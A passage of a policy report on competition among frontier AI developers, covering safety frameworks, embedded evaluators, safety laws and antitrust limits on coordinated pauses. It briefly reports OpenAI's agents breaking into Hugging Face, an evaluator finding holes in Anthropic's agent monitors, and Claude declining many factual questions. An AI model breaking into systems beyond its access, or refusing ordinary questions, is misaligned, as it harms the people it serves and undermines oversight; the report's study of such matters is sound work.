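Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. According to Gallagher, they argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for very large training runs would not tolerate limits on their returns. Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy gives this some support. He wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

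The events of 2026 do not fit the prediction neatly. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in late May, according to Fudan University. It filed confidentially for a stock listing on 1 June, called for a way to coordinate a pause on 4 June and released two powerful models on 9 June. Sceptics concluded that talk of safety was helping to sell the shares. If they are right, investors were rewarding a reputation for caution, at least while that caution was not yet delaying a product.

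Investors also put $65 billion into Anthropic three months after the government blacklisted the company, which said the ban could cost it billions in revenue. No public evidence shows an investor demanding that a developer drop a particular safeguard. Investors more likely influence developers indirectly, since a company that needs so much capital has to stay close to the leading developers to keep raising it.

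### Matching causes to episodes

Companies' stated reasons for defecting are self-serving, because blaming reckless rivals or claiming to understand the risk better is more flattering than admitting they wanted a contract. Most episodes also have several causes at once. The judgements below therefore rely more on timing and conduct than on what the companies said.

| Episode | Likeliest cause | Confidence |
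|---|---|---|
| Three developers delay promised access for British testers, 2023–24 | A breach few people could see | Low: their reasons are unknown |
| OpenAI and Google add competitor clauses, 2025 | Fear of falling behind | Moderate |
| Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2025 | Military business, with competition as the stated reason | Moderate |
| OpenAI promises open weights, 2025 | Entry by DeepSeek | High |
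| OpenAI shortens its safety tests, 2025 | Pressure from rivals and newcomers, made easier by secrecy | Moderate: the sources are anonymous |
| Safety reports arrive late or not at all, 2025 | The gain from launching sooner, helped by vague terms | Moderate for GPT-4.1, lower for the others |
| Six Seoul signatories publish no framework, 2025 | Unclear, though they faced no penalty | Very low |
| xAI releases a model above its own honesty limit, 2025 | The gain from launching, helped by vague terms | Moderate |
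| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Fear of falling behind, with a real change of mind about what one company can achieve | Moderate on the first, low on the second |
| Anthropic's training exposes written reasoning, disclosed in 2026 | A mistake that outsiders could not see | Fairly high, but only Anthropic can confirm it |
| OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes", 2026 | Government pressure and a large immediate gain | High that both mattered, low on which mattered more |
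| Google accepts looser terms, 2026 | A large immediate gain, once others had signed | Moderate |

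## Does one developer's safety practice push others to adopt it?

Competition explains many of the cases where developers loosened a safety practice. Anthropic argues that competition can also lead developers to tighten their practices, because companies that want the same staff and customers have to match whatever their rivals do to attract them. If so, one careful developer could make the whole industry safer without an agreement or a law.

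### The race to the top

Anthropic calls this theory the race to the top. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes three ways it works. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors copy the practices. And when a company publishes a detailed analysis of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better.

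Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and whenever such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

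He also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a company that isn't leading can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

The recruitment story is plausible but hard to check. Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Managers may also discount the message if they know that he asks recruits to deliver it. The evidence would be stronger if the companies that lost the most candidates to Anthropic were also the quickest to change.

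In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is in two races at once, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He considers the safety practice Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate" and so not worth the race towards superintelligence, especially if a company in second place could also set the example. He likes the recruitment effect but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever practice it values, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care.

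Other sceptics doubt that the pressure to improve safety is as strong as the pressure to weaken it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that the market may reward safety to some extent, but warns that intense competition could still lead to a race to the bottom, and recommends that developers work together on safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures but finds limited evidence that these work in the long term. The limited evidence is a weak objection on its own, because most of the measures were less than three years old.

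### When does a rival follow?

Suppose that each of two firms chooses a level of safety, and that its best level depends on its rival's:

own safety = a + b × rival's safety.

Here, a covers everything that makes a firm careful regardless of its rival, such as its managers' convictions, and b measures how the firm responds to its rival's safety level. If the leader raises its safety level by 2, the rival raises its own by 1 when b is 0.5 and lowers it by 1 when b is −0.5. Safety levels are strategic complements when b is positive and strategic substitutes when it is negative.

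The next table starts with both firms at 6 and shows what happens when the leader rises to 8.

| b | Leader | Rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| −0.5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The average rises in every row, so the leader does some good even if its rival relaxes. But a criminal who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. For that kind of danger, the lower figure matters most, and a negative b leaves the public worse off than if the leader had done nothing.

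Staff and customers make b positive if they compare developers' safety and care about the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose business customers bear some of the costs of unsafe AI. These customers will pay more for safer AI, so the provider profits from making its AI safer. But the paper's main model has only one provider, so it better explains why a developer would invest in safety at all than why it would respond to a rival.

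A shared danger can also make b positive. If a disaster at either firm would ruin both, each firm gains more from its own precautions when the other is careful. Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of surviving its rival's carelessness. Cutting its own risk by ten percentage points then raises its overall chance of survival by five points. If the rival becomes more careful and that 50% rises to 90%, the same cut adds nine points. Shared liability, like that of American nuclear operators, works similarly and gives firms a reason to put pressure on a careless one.

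Free-riding lowers b. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms probably do too little exploratory safety research because others can use the results without paying for them. A developer that expects Anthropic to publish a new technique has less reason to look for one itself. It may still end up with a safer model, because copying a technique takes fewer resources than inventing it. Firms' safety research can therefore be a substitute even while their safety practice is a complement, and Amodei's theory requires only that the practice spread.

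A market for less restricted models is a bigger problem for the theory. When a careful developer refuses some customers, its rivals can earn more by serving them. For example, Anthropic's refusal to drop its red lines for the Pentagon left classified work for xAI, OpenAI and Google to take. So b is probably positive for practices that recruits admire and few customers notice, and negative for refusals that send paying customers elsewhere.

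If b is positive but below 1, the rival copies only part of the leader's rise. A positive b also means that the rival follows the leader down. If the leader in the example goes back from 8 to 6, the rival returns from 7 to 6. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to copy recklessness, so imitation can also lower standards. A practice lasts after the leader loses interest only if something else sustains it, such as a law or equipment that a company has already paid for.

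### When silence looks bad

Disclosure can also spread because people draw conclusions when a firm doesn't publish its results. Suppose five developers run the same safety test and score 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Customers assume that any firm that hasn't published its score has the average score of all the firms that haven't. That average is 6 at first, so the firms with 10 and 8 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 4, so the firm with 6 publishes too. The last two average 3, so the firm with 4 publishes. Customers can then work out that the last firm scored 2. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

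The argument holds only if customers know that every firm has a result, trust what firms publish and care about it. The drawbacks of publishing must also be small. If they are equivalent to losing 1.5 points, the firm with 4 will stay silent, because it would gain only one point by separating itself from the firm with 2. Customers will also judge silence less harshly if they think a silent firm may not have run the test.

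Safety reports have often failed to meet these conditions. Most signers of the White House commitments had reported no safety tests by the end of 2024, and they seem to have faced few consequences. Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for its late report on Grok 4, but many customers probably never noticed.

A developer may also withhold a safety warning because it would help a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may then make its next research investment sooner. Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. In this model, silence can be a sign of a large lead as well as of carelessness.

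Paying laboratories to report does not solve the problem. In one of the model's equilibria, a larger subsidy produces more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience can greatly reduce the chance that a public warning prompts the rival to speed up.

Anthropic has acted on the same concern. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That explanation is reasonable, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could also give it.

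### How to recognise a ratchet

Companies often adopt similar practices for reasons that have nothing to do with one another. A practice is good evidence for the race to the top if it meets four conditions:

- One developer adopted it first and gave something up to do so.
- Other developers then adopted it.
- No common cause, such as a government request or a shared scare, explains the timing.
- The practice survived when it became expensive.

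| Practice | First at a cost? | Did others follow? | Common cause? | Survived expense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Yes, though most of the cost came later | Yes, 11 companies | Partly | The documents did, but Anthropic's promise to pause did not |
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within three months | Probably the main reason | So far |
| Testing each other's models, 2025 | No, two companies acted together | No third company joined | Does not arise | Never put to the test |
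| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Yes | OpenAI did, with narrower access | Partly | Too early to tell |

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled theirs on it. METR counted 12 frameworks in December 2025, and Williams and Freund gave the same total early in 2026. Twelve is the best figure for how far the practice spread before January 2026, when California began requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework. Because of that law, new frameworks are no longer good evidence of imitation.

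Anthropic's example was one of several influences on these companies. METR had proposed the idea before Anthropic adopted it, and the Seoul deadline probably prompted Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to publish. OpenAI and Google had published earlier, which is better evidence that companies followed Anthropic of their own accord.

The companies did not copy everything. METR compared the frameworks element by element:

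| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promised some safeguards and some oversight, which most would have wanted anyway. The frameworks of Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver had no conditions for halting development, which is potentially the most expensive promise on the list. Rivals had been slower to copy this part of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic itself removed its general promise to pause two months after METR's count.

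Some followers went further than Anthropic on other points. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation and misaligned models, which Anthropic's framework did not list as categories. Anthropic added a category for sabotage by its own models in February 2026. It may have learned from Google, which would mean that influence ran in both directions. In the same revision, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its categories without explaining why.

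### Safeguards against biological misuse

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" category for biology. In August Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after tests suggested the model was nearing one of its thresholds, and xAI reported that it was filtering questions about biological and chemical weapons.

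Four companies acted within three months, most likely because several companies' models reached similar abilities at about the same time and their safety frameworks then required them to act. The timing is weak evidence of a race to the top, since OpenAI was already preparing before Anthropic moved. According to a passage that METR quotes, OpenAI had warned that models like deep research, which it launched in February, were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. In April it put an automatic monitor for questions about such threats on two other models. Anthropic may have had more influence in 2023, when it gave the others a template for their frameworks.

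Anthropic's threshold applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, while OpenAI's "High" threshold applied to a model that gave a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents a careless rival from making OpenAI's model look harmless by releasing an equally dangerous one, which could happen if the test compared the model with whatever else was available.

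Biological safeguards have lasted better than the promise to pause, even though they use extra computing. An early version of Anthropic's filters needed about 24% more, by the company's own measurement in 2025. Anthropic kept the filters when it rewrote its policy in 2026, but it had already built them, so keeping them was a smaller sacrifice than a pause would have been. Anthropic has not yet had to choose whether to keep the safeguards while losing many customers to a less restrictive model.

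### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, and that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most respects.

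These results were useful, and each company let its main rival publish criticism of its products. But neither was following the other's lead, and the exercise required little of either. No third developer took part, and there is little sign that the exercise became routine.

Rivalry was already limiting the companies' access to each other's models. In early August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep allowing safety tests. Testing unreleased models would be more valuable, but it would also show a competitor how much progress their developer had made. This is the problem in Ding's model, and it makes an outside evaluator more attractive than a rival.

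### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly.

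On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Within hours, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". This is probably the best evidence for the race to the top, because a direct rival matched a burdensome promise. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cited supportive statements by five chief executives, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

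The two companies then acted at different speeds. Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. The Forum's letter, published the same day, said that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture helps companies deploy AI, so its independence needs more scrutiny than a nonprofit's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access.

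OpenAI said on 22 September that outside groups could test its models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Their terms differ, and the table compares two of these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

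| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Anthropic has promised continuing access for evaluators | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's words | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

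Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

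In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

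Anthropic's terms also have limits. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can still insist on removing some sensitive findings. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said this did not describe all its work with evaluators, though it keeps the right to approve reports from firms that are new to it. OpenAI said it usually removed secret details and did not want to approve whole reports.

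METR has already shown some independence in its work at Anthropic. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. A developer that tolerates such criticism is accepting at least some of the practice's downsides.

In the earlier formula, b looks positive but well below 1, because Anthropic made a large promise and OpenAI pledged to match it but did so only partly. Even that may overstate Anthropic's influence, since the summer's break-ins had already led OpenAI to admit outside investigators. OpenAI also presented its November programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz points out that it did not mention Altman's pledge. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Whether OpenAI renews its pilots on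 those terms in 2027 will be a much better test than the September pledges.

### How company practice became law

A law can keep a practice going after the company that started it loses interest. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules on AI. Companies had shown that they could write such frameworks and work under them, so legislators could require an existing practice.

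SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with", and publish a framework, as quoted by METR. The developer must describe, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. It can no longer quietly drop its framework, and violating its own published rules can now be illegal. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

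The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. Signers have to define measurable levels of risk and have qualified outside evaluators test their models. But a developer can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and use another method to show that it complies.

These laws do more to keep safety frameworks in place than to preserve the promises in them. California's SB 53 required Anthropic to have a framework and follow it, but left the company free to rewrite it. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

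Other laws have gone beyond what most companies did voluntarily. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety law, as Charnock and colleagues note. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit may be much less thorough than a review by a team that works inside the company all year, but a developer can't cancel it when it becomes inconvenient.

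### Does law turn a practice into a ceiling?

A legal duty to keep their own promises can discourage developers from making ambitious ones. Suppose a developer is choosing between a modest safety target, which it is certain to meet, and a harder one, which it has a 30% chance of missing. Promising the harder target would earn it 2 more units of goodwill. If missing it would bring only embarrassment, equal to a loss of 3 units, the expected loss is 0.9, so the harder target is worth promising. If a miss would also bring a fine and an investigation, equal to a further loss of 5 units, the expected loss rises to 2.4, and the developer will promise only the modest target.

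Companies can announce ambitious safety goals without legal risk by keeping them separate from the commitments the law can enforce. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the safety goals it introduced in February 2026 are explicitly "no hard commitments". But if the compliance framework promises less than the voluntary policy, the law enforces only the weaker promises.

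Law can also remove a company's reason to go further. Once every developer must publish a framework, recruits can't use it to tell a careful employer from a careless one. Competition over that practice may then stop at the legal minimum, or move to a practice the law doesn't yet require. Events in 2026 fit the second, more hopeful possibility, since eight months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing over embedded evaluators, which the law did not require. The summer's incidents contributed to that competition, so the law deserves little credit for it, but the law evidently did not stop developers from adding to their practices.

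Anthropic now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators too. A company that already pays for a practice gains if the law makes its rivals pay for it as well. The first company to adopt a practice therefore has a selfish reason to turn it into law, and to make sure the law requires no more than the company already does.

A federal law would become a ceiling if it prevented states from setting stricter rules. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over careless conduct. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it covers.

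The wording of a rule also affects whether it becomes a ceiling. A law that listed the best safeguards of 2023 would soon be out of date. The EU's code instead requires a developer to define at least one level of risk that its model has not yet reached, so the developer has to add a new level each time a model reaches the highest one in its framework.

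## What may competitors lawfully agree, and how could they check one another?

Unless a legislature makes every developer follow the same practice, developers that want to restrain themselves together need an understanding with their rivals, and American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Courts would probably accept many shared standards, but an agreed limit on progress closely resembles the kind of deal they treat most harshly.

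### Agreement and imitation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without considering the reasons for it. The per se rule usually applies to agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

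Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A company that decides alone to slow its training does not violate it, and neither do rivals that merely watch and copy one another. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that local telephone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because parallel conduct alone was not enough to suggest a conspiracy.

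The law therefore leaves room for tacit norms, but the oligopoly experiments suggest that these are hard to sustain among more than two firms. Talking would help developers coordinate, but it could also give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds the same difficulty with a joint pause. Firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for defection would each make a pause more effective, but would also help prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

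An unlawful agreement is also fragile, because a participant may report it to escape punishment, as Daimler did with the German carmakers' agreement.

### How would a court treat safety cooperation?

| Arrangement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pause | Possibly illegal per se, as a limit on output | Binding promises to withhold products |
| Shared test standard | Rule of reason | A ban on releasing models that fail, or tests only the leaders can afford |
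| Exchange of safety findings | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Release dates, prices or product plans mixed in with the findings |

Developers that paused together would first have to persuade a court not to treat the pause as illegal per se. Courts sometimes avoid per se treatment when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when a product could not exist without some agreement between competitors. A sports league, for example, needs common rules. AI developers could argue that courts have little experience with joint pauses, but they would struggle to argue that their products depend on one, since they already sell models without pausing together.

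Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Developers might do better to argue that a pause lets them sell more reliable models, since courts count better products as a benefit. But that argument addresses harm to customers better than harm to other people.

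A shared test is easier to defend if it only specifies how to measure a danger. If companies also agree not to release any model that fails, the agreement starts to work like a conditional pause.

Sharing safety findings carries less risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Testing unreleased models is riskier because it reveals a rival's plans.

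Companies may avoid even lawful cooperation, because defending a lawsuit can take years and cost a lot, even if they win. Just Security reported in August 2026 that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. Such accounts are hard to verify, and a company that would rather not cooperate can use fear of lawsuits as an excuse.

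### Is "we will slow if they do" an invitation to collude?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a statement can cause legal trouble on its own. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC has long taken the view that this covers an invitation to collude even if the rival ignores it.

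The FTC has applied this view to public remarks. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts. On a conference call with analysts, the company's chief executive had described the terms on which it would end a price war with its only competitor. Because Valassis settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right.

Like that offer, Anthropic's statement made the company's own restraint depend on its rivals'. But it was much vaguer, with no date, training run or length of pause, and it appeared in an essay that also addressed governments and the public. The FTC would probably find it a weak case. A promise to halt a particular run for three months if two named rivals did too would be much easier for rivals to act on, but it would also be legally riskier. The risk would still be smaller than under Section 1, because private plaintiffs can't sue under Section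 5.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) in California on 18 September 2026, arguing that public statements amounted to an agreement (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

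*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the employees' letter in July. They object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own.

The plaintiffs will struggle if their only evidence is public statements. Saying that an industry should slow down is different from promising a competitor that you will, and each company's training halt in 2026 was tied more closely to its own incidents and decisions than to the other companies' halts. Private messages about when to pause would make the case much stronger. Whatever its outcome, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a concrete reason to discourage the next public reply.

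### Four ways to pause together

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers pause only after a test finds a sufficiently dangerous ability. The developer whose model failed would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers would learn of the result and pause work on similar models. They would resume once the first developer had investigated the problem and its model had met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test it had failed.

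The four versions of the scheme differ in who polices them. The last column gives Felstead's view of the antitrust risk.

| Version | Who detects a breach | Who responds | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | The public, through criticism | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The other developers, through penalties in the contract | The developers together | High |
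| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everybody's models | The auditor, which can refuse permission to resume | The auditor | Medium |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator, through fines | The regulator, on an auditor's advice | None |

A voluntary pause is the easiest arrangement to start, but it depends entirely on pressure. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

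Under a contract to pause, rivals could claim a penalty from a developer that defected, but in many countries they would struggle to force it to stop. If the penalty was $200 million and the developer expected to earn $500 million by continuing, it could pay and still come out ahead. This version also exposes developers to the most legal risk, because competitors would be directly limiting one another's output.

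Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor comes closest to being both effective and realistic. The auditor would apply the same tests to every developer, and developers would not need to inspect one another. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust experts, think separate contracts with a third party might avoid the legal problem. Felstead is less sure, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. An auditor with objective tests and little discretion would help the companies argue that the rule of reason should apply.

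Developers may also hesitate to give one organisation so much power over their revenue. If they hired different auditors instead, a company falling behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

A legally required pause avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But a weak law may stop very little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed American framework under which the government's AI testing centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, a bill introduced in July by two House members would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. An audit requirement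 could help detect a breach, but it would not oblige developers to pause.

### Could the government make cooperation safer?

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would probably respond to a specific plan. Guidelines could reassure many companies at once, but the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to the Mercatus Center, they asked for public comments on new ones on 23 February 2026. The old guidelines would have helped the leading developers little, because one safe zone required a combined market share of 20% or less and another required at least three independent rival research efforts. Neither a letter nor guidelines would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

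The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers somewhat more protection. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts and to organisations that develop standards. If they notify the government, it can also limit damages to actual losses, so a plaintiff who lost $100 million would receive $100 million instead of $300 million. Developers could probably use the act to design safety tests together. But it doesn't cover agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

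A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

- Companies could share information and assistance about serious AI risks, including weapons, loss of control and theft by foreign adversaries.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the danger and the planned restriction.

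Companies would have to notify the department but would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was essentially their only purpose. This could be difficult, since a pause also saves money on computing and may protect a company's lead. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, which would protect sensitive security information but make it harder for smaller competitors to discover an agreement that hurt them.

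The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, with a matching one in the House. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) emphasised the threat of foreign companies copying American models, not a slowdown. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), though the title suggests that it did not last.

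No exemption appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January. New guidelines also still seem to be pending. In mid-November, antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were calling for guidance. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance or prompt review letters would help.

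### Would an exemption protect the public or the leaders?

Sceptics suspect that the leading developers want permission to stop competing. Amodei publicly asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman said companies could begin the work without an exemption. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had sought a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

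Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also questioned the companies' sincerity. He had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, which suggests that he is not hostile to all cooperation. One expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

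A shared standard can protect large companies from smaller competitors, even if the large companies sincerely support it. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue to test one model, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue spends 20%. A pause can also help the leading developers by letting them keep selling their current models without paying to train new ones.

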